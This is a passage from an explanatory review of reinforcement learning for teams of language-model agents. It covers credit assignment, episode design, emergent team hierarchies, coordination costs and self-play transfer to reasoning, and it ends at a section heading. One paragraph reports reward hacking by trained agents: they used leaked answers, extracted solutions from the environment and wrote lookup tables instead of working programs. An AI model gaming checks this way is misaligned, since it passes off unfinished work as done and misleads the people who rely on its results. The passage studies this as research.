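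Some recent projects apply the same idea to language models. Zarov and colleagues mention a 2026 method, Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization, that estimates what the outcome would have been without a given agent. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains a main agent together with the subagents that do research for it, and instead uses another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, as a judge that labels each subagent's report. The judge sees the question, the correct answer, the subagent's instructions, its report and the evidence its tools returned, but not the main agent's final response or whether the team succeeded.

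The judge can therefore approve a good report that the main agent ignored, which a counterfactual replay would score at zero. The judge's labels affect only how the team's advantage reaches the subagents, and a separate check of the final answer sets the team's reward. A judge takes less compute than a replay, but the policy will learn any consistent mistakes in its labels, and averaging over more rollouts won't remove them.

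### Separate comparisons for each agent and turn

A more basic problem with using GRPO for teams is that it compares several responses to the same prompt, but after the first turn no two rollouts have the same prompt. For example, when one agent writes a program and another writes tests for it, the second-turn prompt contains the first turn's program and tests, which differ between rollouts. If GRPO compares only responses to identical prompts, each group contains one response. That response's reward equals the group's mean, so its advantage is zero.

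Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, solve this by branching at every turn. Their method, AT-GRPO, works like this:

1. The current agent writes four candidate responses to the same prompt.
2. The program scores each one and calculates advantages within this group of four.
3. It carries out the candidate with the highest reward and discards the other three, though all four count in training.
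4. The next agent does the same from the resulting state.

Two agents taking four turns each make eight decisions. If each agent samples four responses at every decision, following all of them would lead to 4⁸ = 65,536 endings. AT-GRPO continues from only one response at each decision, so it generates 32 responses in total, the same number as four complete rollouts.

Each candidate's reward combines a team reward with a local reward for the agent's own part:

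r_i = α · r_team + r_local,i

Zhao and colleagues set α to 1. In programming, the team reward is the share of trusted tests that the generated program passes. The coder's local reward is its own program's pass rate, and the tester's is the share of its tests that a correct reference program passes. The tester therefore scores low if its tests demand the wrong behaviour. But this rule alone would give it full marks for tests so easy that any program passes them, so local rewards also need careful design.

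Zhao and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, with extended reasoning switched off. On long planning tasks, the trained teams solved 96.0% to 99.5% of problems, compared with 14.0% to 47.0% for a single agent trained with GRPO. The largest difference was 84 percentage points, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban with the larger model. Average gains were smaller in coding (3.87 to 7.62 points) and mathematics (9.0 to 17.93 points).

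These figures can't be attributed to AT-GRPO's way of dividing the reward, because the team also differs from the single agent in having several roles and a workflow connecting them. Zhao and colleagues found that this workflow beat a single agent even without training. In planning, performance rose from almost complete failure to almost complete success, which suggests that the workflow avoided a problem that repeatedly stopped the single agent.

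AT-GRPO also needs a score after every turn. A program can be scored as soon as its tests run, but a research plan may prove good or bad only hours later. Because training always continues from the best of four candidate responses, agents rarely practise recovering from a teammate's poor response. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) also samples several responses at each turn of a discussion, but picks one at random to continue. It also divides credit more finely by separately rewarding the parts of a message, which may include useful information, a repetition and a question.

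### Free-riding by a reviewer

The assistant in the example does no work, but a shared reward can also go to an agent that does its work badly. *TRACER* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team in which a proposer answers a question and a reviewer judges the answer. If the reviewer calls a right answer wrong and the proposer ignores the criticism, the team still succeeds, so a shared reward reinforces the reviewer's mistake.

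TRACER gives each role its own reward. The proposer gets +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. The reviewer gets +1 for a correct judgement, −1 for an incorrect one and 0 for an unreadable one. Suppose the reviewer judges a correct answer four times, approving it three times and rejecting it once. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so each approval has an advantage of +0.58 and the rejection has −1.73. If the proposer would have kept its answer each time, a shared reward would give all four judgements the same return, and so an advantage of zero.

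The method also trains a small controller for each agent that decides whether the agent speaks or skips its turn. The controller's only inputs are the round number and a running vote on the current answer. The vote rises by one when the reviewer approves and falls by one when it objects. The controller learns by regret matching, which chooses actions in proportion to their accumulated positive regret. An action's regret is how much better it would have done than the controller's current policy.

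For example, a proposer's controller starts by speaking half the time. The current answer is right, so skipping is worth +1, but a new answer would be wrong, so speaking is worth −1. The current policy is worth zero on average, so the regret is +1 for skipping and −1 for speaking. The controller will now always skip in this state. The next time this state occurs, the current answer is wrong and a new one would be right. The policy of always skipping is worth −1, so skipping adds a regret of 0 and speaking adds 2. Both total regrets are now 1, so the controller goes back to speaking half the time.

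Skipping keeps an unsure reviewer from talking a proposer out of a correct answer, and it saves tokens. Like AT-GRPO, Li and colleagues' method avoids an exponential number of branches by adding only one response per turn to the conversation.

Role-specific rewards prevent the false critic from free-riding. But they reward correctness rather than usefulness, so a reviewer that correctly rejects an answer gets +1 whether or not its objection helps the proposer find a better one. The developer also has to know in advance what each role should do and how to check it. That is easy for a reviewer of mathematics answers, but much harder for a specialist whose role another agent has just invented.

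### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot AI reduced the problem by training only K2.5's orchestrator. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), the model's technical report, describes the subagents as saved versions of the model whose weights no longer change. The orchestrator reads their reports as it would read search results, but the training update excludes their tokens. The Kimi Team chose this design because whether the answer is correct doesn't show how well each subagent did.

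Freezing the subagents also stops them from changing while the orchestrator learns to use them. The Kimi Team planned one exception, starting with small subagents to save computation and switching to larger ones later.

The orchestrator's reward under this method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning or PARL, has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because otherwise it tends to do everything itself, a failure the Kimi Team call "serial collapse". But the orchestrator can earn that reward by creating dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents complete. The last term, r_perf, scores the team's answer.

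If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.1 and each term runs from 0 to 1, an orchestrator that solves a problem alone gets 1.0, and one that solves it with a full set of working subagents gets 1.2. An orchestrator that fails but assigns many trivial subtasks, all of which get completed, still gets 0.2. On a problem too hard for every attempt, this strategy would earn the highest reward. The Kimi Team therefore reduce both weights to zero during training, so that eventually only the answer is rewarded.

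They also limit the length of an episode in "critical steps", which count only the slowest subagent at each stage:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

If the orchestrator uses one step to assign work that takes three subagents 10, 10 and 40 steps, the stage lasts 41 steps. Dividing the same 60 steps evenly would shorten it to 21. A fourth subagent helps only if it takes work from the slowest one.

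Published descriptions differ on what the first term measures. The Kimi Team call it an "instantiation reward", a reward for creating subagents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes it as a reward for real speedup over working serially, which would be much harder to earn by giving subagents pointless tasks. The same paper concludes that Moonshot has not published enough about its data, optimiser and ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) for others to reproduce PARL.

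According to the announcement on Moonshot's Kimi website, the finished model can direct up to 100 subagents through 1,500 tool calls. In searches that require collecting many items, the team scored 79.0% on F1, which penalises both missing and wrong items, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, according to the technical report. The team was also up to 4.5 times as fast. Because both comparisons are with a single agent, they support using a trained orchestrator but don't show that freezing the subagents was better than training them.

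Training can't correct the faults of a frozen subagent. If one buries its main finding on the third page of a report, it will keep doing so unless the orchestrator learns to write instructions that prevent it. Zarov and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues (2025) in which language models trained together collaborated better than models trained separately. The orchestrator also still has a credit problem, because one final score has to cover all its decisions about which subagents to create and what to ask them.

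### One advantage for every token

General Reasoning, the company behind Avalon-M1-Mini, trained the whole team together and did not try to divide credit among its members. The team has a chief executive and up to eight specialists. They all share one set of weights, so each differs from the others only in its instructions, its tools and what it has read. The model has 120 billion parameters, of which about 12 billion are active for any one token.

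Rewards arrive when an agent's tool call achieves something, such as making a test pass. The training program could have kept a separate account for each agent. Instead, Zarov and colleagues add everything up:

R_i = Σ_k Σ_t r_i,k,t

Here i indexes the rollout, k the agent and t the token. If a developer's tool calls earn 3 points, a tester's earn 1 and the chief executive's earn none, the team's return is 4. The program compares returns within groups of 16 teams on the same task and gives each team's resulting advantage to every token that any of its nine agents wrote. It drops groups in which all 16 returns are equal.

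A few environments need a different formula, because the teams manage money and the natural measure, the logarithm of wealth, falls without limit as a team approaches ruin. There the advantage is:

A_i = (1/β) · (e^(βR_i) / mean of e^(βR) − 1)

With β at 0.2582, no team's advantage can fall below −1/β, or about −3.9, before a final scaling. Only the size of the gaps between teams changes, so a team with a higher return still gets a higher advantage, and all its members still get the same one.

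Some of the training rules do single out individual agents. If an agent repeats the same short string 20 times or more, the program excludes its tokens from the update. It also excludes turns in which a tool call leaks into the reasoning. These rules catch mechanical faults and don't measure an agent's contribution. Another rule applies to whole teams. In some environments where rewards can be negative, a team that did nothing would score higher than one that tried and lost, so the program ignores rollouts with a reward of zero.

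The model also receives a penalty for hiring too few specialists. Each task has a limit on team size, and the penalty is proportional to the number of unfilled places. With a limit of eight, a chief executive that hires five is penalised for three vacancies, at a rate that depends on the environment. About 20% of rollouts have a limit of zero and train the model to work alone. The penalty ensures that the model practises teamwork, but it also means that a large team is not evidence that the model found one useful. It could encourage free-riding too, since hiring an idle specialist avoids the penalty just as well as hiring a busy one.

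Performance still improved on tasks outside the training set, as the earlier before-and-after comparison showed. Zarov and colleagues conclude that explicit credit for each agent is "not a prerequisite for learning useful organisational behaviour" in settings like theirs. Their results support this modest claim, but do not show whether individual credit would have produced a larger improvement, or the same improvement with less training.

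The paper gives three reasons why its training signal is noisy. Episodes can run to millions of tokens, most of which may have had little to do with the result. A shared advantage gives some agents too much credit and others too little. The training covers 147 environments, so each kind of task gets only a small part of every batch.

Training began with 200 groups (3,200 rollouts) per update and ended with up to 900 groups (14,400 rollouts). Spread evenly, that is about 22 rollouts per environment at the start and 98 at the end. By the 1/√n rule, the error in measuring one agent's effect on the success rate would be about 21 percentage points at the start and 10 at the end, so an update could easily push a habit that matters in only one environment in the wrong direction. For a habit that helps everywhere, such as answering a teammate's question, the measurement uses all 3,200 rollouts even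 at the start, and the error falls to about 2 percentage points. A flat advantage should therefore teach general teamwork sooner than the skills of a particular role.

Even these batches were smaller than Zarov and colleagues wanted. They estimate that training stayed below the critical batch size, beyond which a larger batch gives little further benefit. They also don't know whether the method would work for teams of hundreds.

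DeepSeek, too, bases the reward on the team's result. Zarov and colleagues report that the reward for its V4.1-Flash model also includes a collaboration bonus and a latency penalty. Avalon-M1-Mini's training instead has a time limit, under which two teams with the same return get the same reward even if one finishes earlier. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), calls its multi-agent experiments preliminary and describes a lead agent whose teammates all edit one copy of the code and see each other's changes immediately. Credit is particularly hard to assign in this setup because one agent's bug can make another agent's tests fail.

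Three developers have added a reward for teamwork itself: Moonshot for creating subagents, General Reasoning for filling places and DeepSeek for collaborating. The developers apparently found, or expected, that their models wouldn't use a team enough if only the result was rewarded. Moonshot gradually reduces its reward to zero, so by the end of training K2.5 benefits from creating subagents only when they lead to better answers.

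### What the comparisons cover

The most direct test of individual credit comes from games. Zarov and colleagues cite two studies, from 2020 and 2022, in which agents with shared weights learned StarCraft tasks from the team's reward alone and did as well as agents trained with counterfactual baselines or value factorisation. The hide-and-seek agents of Baker and colleagues also developed a division of labour under a team reward. This is good evidence that the elaborate methods are less necessary than they once seemed. But learning from a team reward alone depends on having millions of short episodes, which game agents can play, while a team of language models may need several hours for a single episode.

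For language models, the closest comparison so far is Yuan and colleagues' experiment with Hanabi, where removing separate credit for each turn lowered performance by only 2.4 points in the game the model had trained on. But that experiment divided credit among one player's moves, and Hanabi's two players always score the same, so it offers little evidence about how to credit an idle member of a team of nine.

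Zarov and colleagues did not train a second version of Avalon-M1-Mini with credit for each agent, and they offer their method as a baseline for others to improve on. They also lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same environments with the same amount of computation. A fair comparison would give one base model the same tasks, team size and total computation under each way of dividing the reward, counting the replays used by counterfactual methods and the tokens used by judges toward that total.

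The result would probably depend on team size. If each member of a team of n agents changes the success rate by an amount proportional to 1/n, the number of rollouts needed to detect its effect grows with n². A team of ninety would then need a hundred times as many rollouts as a team of nine, and each rollout would run ten times as many agents. Estimating each member's contribution may therefore be necessary with ninety agents, even if it is only helpful with nine.

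## How team training episodes are built and what organisation emerges

A shared advantage reinforces whatever the better-scoring teams did, so what a model learns depends on what the agents can do in an episode, how long they have and which results earn points. Zarov and colleagues described all three for Avalon-M1 and tracked how its teams organised themselves over 200 updates.

### One episode from start to finish

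One of their training tasks is to write a chess engine in the programming language Rust. An episode goes like this:

1. The chief executive (CEO) receives the task and a limit on team size. It begins in a planning mode, where it decides how many specialists to hire and what each will do.
2. It hires the specialists. Each one starts with a job title, a description that the CEO has written and the tools that the CEO has chosen. The CEO can hire, fire or change an agent's tools at any time, but the harness blocks hires above the limit.
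3. The CEO opens channels on a message board, and the specialists start work on a shared set of files.
4. Specialists post to channels, message each other directly and file reports to the CEO. They put longer documents, such as plans and research notes, in a shared archive.
5. The episode ends when the environment signals that the task is over, when the CEO gives its final answer or when time runs out.

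Agents choose how closely to follow each channel. An agent with a full subscription sees every post in its next turn, and one with a light subscription sees a snippet and a pointer to the rest. A muted channel delivers nothing unless a post mentions the agent by name. Messages arrive only after the recipient finishes its current turn, so they never interrupt its work. An agent can use a tool to wait when it needs a teammate's result to continue.

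Any agent can also read a teammate's full trace, the record of its work so far, which agents in *s3* cannot do. The harness keeps these traces because agents lose detail over a long episode. When an agent's context reaches about 115,000 tokens, the harness replaces the older part with a summary of at most 12,000 tokens.

In one chess episode from update 112, an agent titled lead engineer reported to the CEO after 187 minutes. The engine compiled and passed 1,150 of 1,270 tests. The agent sorted the remaining failures into three groups and named the teammate working on each. The time limit at that stage of training was about 220 minutes, so the team had roughly half an hour left.

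### Why teams need a deadline

A shared reward gives each agent credit for its teammates' progress, but it gives a team no reason to work in parallel. Suppose a project has four parts, each worth one point and an hour's work for one agent. A single agent earns one point an hour. A team of four spends half an hour planning, then earns four points an hour.

| Time limit | Single agent's points | Team's points |
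|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 2 |
| 2 hours | 2 | 4 |
| 5 hours or none | 4 | 4 |

With no time limit, the team and the single agent both earn 4 points, so training favours neither. With a two-hour limit, the team earns twice as much as the single agent. But the team only overtakes the single agent after 40 minutes, so planning wastes time under a very short limit. A deadline therefore rewards coordination only if coordination saves more time than it takes and the limit is tight enough to stop the slower approach from finishing.

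This works only if unfinished work receives some credit. If the project scored zero until all four parts were complete, every team would score zero under a one-hour limit, and the model would have nothing to learn from. Zarov and colleagues therefore focused on tasks with "anytime" returns, where the score is meaningful whenever the episode stops. Examples are the value of a portfolio, the share of tests that a program passes and the points in a game such as NetHack. The chess team had passed 91% of the tests when the lead engineer reported, but would have scored zero under a pass-or-fail rule.

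For the time limit, Zarov and colleagues calculate time from what the agents do, because real time on a shared cluster depends on how busy the servers are. In their evaluations, writing counts as one second per 50 tokens, reading as one second per 15,000 tokens, and tool use as the time the tools actually ran. Each agent has its own clock, and the episode's length is the time on the clock that is furthest ahead.

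On this clock, writing a thousand-token report takes 20 seconds, but reading it takes less than a tenth of a second. If training used the same rates, the model had a strong incentive to limit how much its agents wrote to each other, but almost none to limit how much they read.

The limit on episode length started at 2 hours and rose by about a minute per update to just over 5 hours. Short episodes give feedback sooner, and longer ones give a team time to recover what it spent on hiring and planning. Zarov and colleagues did not systematically measure whether this schedule made training more efficient.

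### Environments, curricula and reward hacks

Training drew on 147 environments containing 2.2 million tasks, of which the model saw 30,509. General Reasoning built most of the environments. Many of these covered quantitative finance, scientific research and machine learning, and others involved rebuilding a well-known open-source program in a different language. The rest came from public collections and included mathematical proofs and software repairs. Many of the public environments were added partway through training, as other groups released them.

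The rising time limit is one of three curricula. Another chooses environments, favouring those where the average reward is changing fastest. Falls count as well as rises, since a falling score may mean the model is losing a skill. The program smooths these changes over many updates and measures them relative to the environment's usual fluctuation. If the result is 0.2 for chess and 0.1 for betting, it chooses chess e^((0.2 − 0.1)/0.1) ≈ 2.7 times as often as betting.

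Within each environment, the curriculum starts with tasks the model has never seen. Once these run out, it favours tasks on which the 16 teams in a group recently had the most unequal results, because these produce the largest advantages. It also occasionally picks tasks the model hasn't tried for a long time. In the largest environments new tasks probably never ran out, so ranking tasks by how unequal their results were would have mattered mostly in small ones.

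Nearly all of the public environments had faults. Some had incomplete instructions or no reference solution, and others allowed reward hacking, in which agents earn points without doing the intended work. Zarov and colleagues list hacks such as using leaked reference answers, recovering solutions from the environment and writing a lookup table instead of a working program. Agents could also guarantee a minimum score by always giving the same answer. When tasks required building software from scratch, some solutions delegated the work, presumably to existing programs.

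Such flaws are especially harmful under a shared reward, because the whole team gets credit for one agent's exploit. The other eight agents can also learn the exploit from a single post.

### What changed over 200 updates

The teams' organisation changed considerably during training:

| Measure | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hires with lead titles, in 15 software-building environments | about 1% | 11% |
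| Rollouts with at least one peer review | 40% | 67% |
| Opening plans that split software by component | 71% | 36% |
| Opening plans with a build, test and review pipeline | 22% | 49% |
| Rollouts in which a specialist plans or offers to help a teammate | 10% | close to 60% |

The share of lead roles stayed near 1% for the first 80 updates, then rose steadily to 11%. That is close to the 12.5% share in a team of eight specialists with one lead. Lead titles also rose from about 2% of hires to 8.2% on EdgeBench, a held-out set of research and engineering problems.

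The lead's title matched a difference in how the teams worked. In software teams of three or more specialists, each specialist read the lead's trace 15 times as often as another colleague's and messaged the lead 3.3 times as often. The CEO read the lead's trace 25 times as often as any other specialist's, and checked the other specialists 89% less than in teams without a lead.

Economists have long predicted hubs like this. Radner argued in 1993 that managers save time for the level above by summarising their subordinates' work, and Bolton and Dewatripont argued in 1994 that costly information tends to flow through one central agent. Avalon's leads were central but did little summarising. They made twice as many work-producing tool calls as other specialists, and only 6.5% of their calls were for coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. Zarov and colleagues compare this to the "surgical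 team" in Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*, where one programmer writes the core of the program and the others provide support.

The opening plans changed in the same direction. Early CEOs tended to give each specialist a separate component, while later ones more often had one agent build most of the product and others test and review it. In an early episode with the task of making a football management game, every specialist reported to the CEO. In a later one, a lead developer built the first version for others to extend, and an independent tester reported directly to the CEO.

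Another language model classified the plans in 7,906 rollouts, and a human audit confirmed its classifications 95% of the time. On three held-out software benchmarks, the share of plans that split work by component fell even further, from 62% to 17%.

The rise in peer review is harder to interpret because the time limit also rose. Suppose reviews happen at a constant rate and 60% of two-hour episodes have none. Then 0.6^2.5 = 28% of five-hour episodes would have none, so 72% would contain a review even if the agents' behaviour had not changed. That is more than the 67% Zarov and colleagues measured.

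Other measures suggest that teams' reviewing habits did change. The tokens used to write and read reviews rose from about 900 to 2,900 per hour of team activity, and the share of hires with reviewing titles doubled from 13% to 26%. Reviews also became more common on held-out benchmarks, where the training limit did not apply. By the final checkpoint, between 64% and 87% of teams on these benchmarks had at least one review.

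**Offers of help.** Longer episodes can explain only a small part of this increase, since by the same arithmetic they would raise a share of 10% to about 23%, not 60%. The later offers were also more specific. In a betting task, one specialist looked in the shared files for a forecasting model, found none, and asked the teammate building it how it was going and whether help would be useful. However, the figure counts plans and offers in the agents' reasoning, so it does not measure how often agents helped or whether the help improved the result.

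The roles also changed outside software. In business simulations, the share of risk specialists rose by 5.8 percentage points. In deep research tasks, the share of research roles fell by 10.9 points and the share of verification roles rose by 6.4 points. These changes are fairly small after 200 updates, and Zarov and colleagues expect clearer specialisation to take more training.

### What coordination costs

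Zarov and colleagues use a simple model of how coordination grows with the size of a team. Each line of communication takes up a share c of the time of the agents at both ends. If all n agents talk to each other, each has n − 1 lines, so the share of time spent coordinating is:

u = c(n − 1)

In a hierarchy, every agent except the one at the top reports to one other agent, which makes n − 1 lines for the whole team. Each line takes time from two agents, so the average share is:

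u = 2c(n − 1) / n

With a CEO and one specialist there is only one line, and both formulas give c. Such teams spent 12% of their working time on coordination, meaning tool calls that act on other agents or on the shared organisation. Setting c to 0.12 gives these predictions:

| Agents, including the CEO | Everyone connected | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 24% | 16% |
| 5 | 48% | 19% |
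| 9 | 96% | 21% |

A fully connected team of nine would have almost no time left for the task. The measured share for nine agents was 30%, much closer to the hierarchy's share. That is still more than a strict hierarchy of any size would need, because 2c(n − 1)/n is always below 2c, or 24%.

A few extra lines would roughly account for the gap. A team with L lines spends 2cL/n of its time on them, so 30% corresponds to about 11 lines, which is about three more than the 8 in a strict hierarchy of nine agents and far fewer than the 36 in a fully connected team. The extra lines agree with Zarov and colleagues' finding that larger teams add coordination between specialists rather than more traffic through the CEO. They fitted c to teams of all sizes instead of setting it from the smallest, which brings the hierarchy's prediction closer to the measured shares.

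This is good evidence that the agents did not all talk to each other, but weak evidence that training produced a hierarchy, because the formula depends only on the number of lines. Eight specialists who all report to the CEO, as was typical early in training, have eight lines, the same number as a team with a lead in the middle. The measurements also come only from the last 50 updates, so they cannot show whether the pattern changed.

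Large teams may also have coordinated too much. Among teams attempting the same task, those that barely coordinated and those that coordinated heavily both scored below average. Large teams did best when they spent 15% to 20% of their working time coordinating, well below the 30% average for a full team. But it is unclear whether heavy coordination lowered scores, since a team that runs into trouble has more to discuss.

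More specialists also wrote more code, but not in proportion. Zarov and colleagues found that lines of code grew roughly as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks (about 3.9 times as much). It was 0.31 (about 1.9 times as much) on tasks with a fixed specification, which limits how much useful code there is to write.

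Leaving the CEO out of N also lowers these exponents. Zarov and colleagues calculate that a team whose output grew exactly in proportion to its size, CEO included, would still appear to have an exponent of 0.73. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, especially for teams that have learned to spend more of their effort on testing.

### Models that learned to think alone

Brown told Patel in their September interview that the earlier models whose reasoning suffered from messages also seemed to prefer working alone, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*.

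Single-task training would naturally produce this behaviour. A teammate's half-finished idea is unfamiliar input, and the model has never been rewarded for responding to one. The habit may even have been useful, because ignoring distractions helps an agent that works alone.

Avalon's harness makes the adjustment easier by holding messages until the end of a turn and letting agents mute channels. The developers also started with a base model and a small set of examples, so they had less training in solitary reasoning to undo. About 90% of the reinforcement learning tokens came from team episodes.

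Hugging Face's guide *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (November 2026) gives instructions for a much smaller experiment in which a model learns to communicate. Training the team takes about five hours on two H200 processors and costs roughly $50. Four agents share one copy of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters. Each holds a whole number from 1 to 99, as in the number task in *s3*, and one of them has to submit all four in the right order. The reward is based on the team's result, with a penalty for the tokens the agents generate.

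According to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary of the guide, the success rate over 75 updates rose from an average of 6.6% in the first five to 82.3% in the last five. Tokens per team fell from about 13,000 to 8,000. The final model solved 26 of 32 problems (81%) kept out of training, so it had not simply memorised the training problems.

The guide also tests whether more attempts could replace training. An untrained team made eight attempts at each problem, and a selection step picked one. This succeeded 37.5% of the time and used about 103,000 tokens per problem. That rate is close to what chance would produce, since at least one of eight attempts will succeed in 1 − 0.934^8 = 42% of cases if each has a 6.6% chance of success. One attempt by the trained team succeeded about twice as often with a thirteenth as many tokens.

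The size of the effect may vary between runs. The guide repeated the experiment with TRL, Hugging Face's training library, and the model solved 60.9% of held-out problems after 50 updates. That run was shorter than the original, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The token penalty also trains different behaviour from Avalon's deadline. It encourages short messages but does not reward working in parallel, because four agents writing for one minute use as many tokens as one agent writing for four minutes. In this task the agents have to communicate anyway.

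### How much of the organisation was learned

Avalon's harness appoints a CEO, requires a plan and gives specialists a tool for reporting upwards, so every team has a central manager before training begins. The penalty for unfilled places also pushes the CEO to find jobs for up to eight specialists. A project may not divide neatly into eight parts, and testing and reviewing are obvious jobs for any specialists left over, which could explain some of the growth in reviewing roles.

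The starting examples are another source of ready-made habits. Before reinforcement learning, the developers trained the base model on 38,374 examples from another language model, GLM-5.2. They kept the set small to limit its influence, whereas some other open models start with 10 million examples or more. But the base model had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including descriptions of software companies with lead engineers, testers and code reviews. The surgical team also comes from a well-known book.

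Some models form hierarchies without weight updates during the task. Zarov and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes a team of a hundred agents that had only messaging tools. When the task was writing formal mathematical proofs, about a dozen agents became deputies between the main lead and the rest. The same model's team stayed flat on a knowledge-base task. The agents apparently adapted their organisation to the task within a single episode, although Anthropic may have trained the model with other agents beforehand.

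Organisation that forms this way is not always useful. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a test in which 50 copies of GPT-6.1 Sol had three hours to build a settlement. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one block of wheat. The colony survived but never prospered. Training like Avalon's would tend to reduce such meetings, because teams lose points by holding them.

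Reinforcement learning selects among behaviours that a model already produces occasionally. Leads made up about 1% of hires for the first 80 updates, so the model could appoint them from the start but seldom did. The later rise in leads and the shift towards one main builder are therefore the parts of the organisation most plausibly due to training. Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek agents had no training on human text and still divided up their work under a team reward, so agents can learn to do that without human examples.

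These changes did not necessarily make the teams better, because a shared advantage can also spread habits that don't help. Zarov and colleagues say that the contribution of each change to performance is unresolved. They suggest a less directive design in which a group of agents starts without a CEO and organises itself. If leads still appeared in such teams, the CEO role could not be the cause, though the agents could still have learned the pattern from human text.

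## Whether training with others improves a single model's reasoning

A team can become better organised without any of its members reasoning better. To find out whether training with others has improved a model's own reasoning, researchers have to test it alone on problems unlike its training tasks and compare it with the same model given a similar amount of other training. Liu and colleagues did most of this with SPIRAL, their method of self-play on TicTacToe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation. The games contain no mathematics problems, so a higher mathematics score can't come from practising similar questions.

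### From three-card poker to mathematics

Liu and colleagues tested their models on six sets of mathematics problems and two broader tests, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). The first version of their paper reported that after self-play on Kuhn Poker alone, Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 8.6 percentage points on mathematics, from an average of 31.1% to 39.7%, and by 8.4 points on general reasoning.

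A later version reports gains of up to 10% over eight benchmarks and four models, again in points. Its extended results give these averages over the eight benchmarks:

| Model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play on three games | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
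| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 74.3 | 71.9 | 75.3 | 1.0 |

The last row averages the separate benchmark scores, because the averages printed in the paper (74.10 before and 75.91 after) don't match them.

The first three models are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in answering questions. They gained 8 to 10 points. The other three, which had already been through such training, gained 1 to 2 points.

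The large gains are unlikely to be due to luck in training. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the four-billion-parameter model using three random seeds, the average score was 44.5 and varied by about half a point.

Results on individual benchmarks are less reliable. The two sets from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) have 30 problems each, and the AMC set has 40. Each set counts as much toward the average as MMLU-Pro, which has thousands of questions, so these 100 problems account for 43% of the smaller Qwen model's average gain. But the model also gained 11.3 points on MMLU-Pro, so the improvement isn't confined to small tests.

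The starting scores are uncertain too. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 65.8% in the paper's main results and 73.4% in the extended ones. The poker-trained model scored 76.4% in both, so the gain from self-play was either 10.6 points or 3.0. On the AMC problems, the base model scored lower in the extended results, at 42.4% compared with 50.0%. The averages over all eight benchmarks differ by only about one point and are a safer guide than any single test.

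Liu and colleagues also argue that each game teaches its own skill and that the skills combine. Training on poker alone brought the average to 43.4, TicTacToe alone to 41.3, and negotiation alone to 40.0. Training on all three brought it to 44.5, but poker and TicTacToe together reached only 41.3, worse than poker alone.

Results on unfamiliar games are also mixed. A model trained only on poker won 91.7% of its games of Pig Dice, a game about when to stop rolling, against models trained on the other two games. The model trained on TicTacToe won 56.0% of its games of Snake, which also depends on positions on a grid. But against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the TicTacToe model won less often at Connect Four than the poker model did (30.8% vs. 39.1%), although Connect Four is much more like TicTacToe than poker. The benefit of combining games is clearest in Liar's Dice, where the model trained on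 all three won 51.4% and no single-game model won more than 31.4%.

### Imitation and fixed opponents

For the imitation comparison, Liu and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, play against itself and kept 25,000 winning games. They trained the smaller models to copy the winner's reasoning and moves. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 5.7 points, a little over half the gain from self-play. Increasing the number of games to 52,000 did not raise the score further.

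Much of the gain is therefore available without an opponent during training. But the imitating model learned from a teacher eight times its size, while the self-play model had no teacher and still scored higher. The effect of imitation also varied between models. It produced about two-thirds of the self-play gain in Qwen3-8B-Base and less than a sixth in Octothinker, and it made the two strongest models worse.

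The comparison with fixed opponents comes closer to testing the value of an opponent that learns. All four rows below concern the same base model, and the three trained versions used Kuhn Poker with identical settings:

| Training | Mathematics (6 tests) | GPQA and MMLU-Pro | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| Against Mistral-Small-3 | 26.3 | 39.6 | 29.6 |
| Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 29.4 | 45.4 | 33.4 |
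| Self-play | 42.0 | 47.4 | 43.4 |

Both models trained against fixed opponents scored lower on average than the untrained model. This is good evidence that the choice of opponent matters for mathematics. But the model trained against Gemini gained almost as much on the two broader tests as the self-play model did, so most of the gain on those tests did not require an opponent that improves.

Gemini also gave the model less to learn from early on, because the model won none of its first games. A fairer comparison would use a fixed opponent at the model's starting level, such as a frozen copy of the base model. If self-play still transferred better, the advantage would have to come from the opponent's learning rather than its initial strength.

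The size of the gap is also uncertain. In the paper's text, self-play leads the Gemini-trained model by 5 points on mathematics and 3 on general reasoning, but in the extended results it leads by 12.6 and 2.

### Three reasoning patterns

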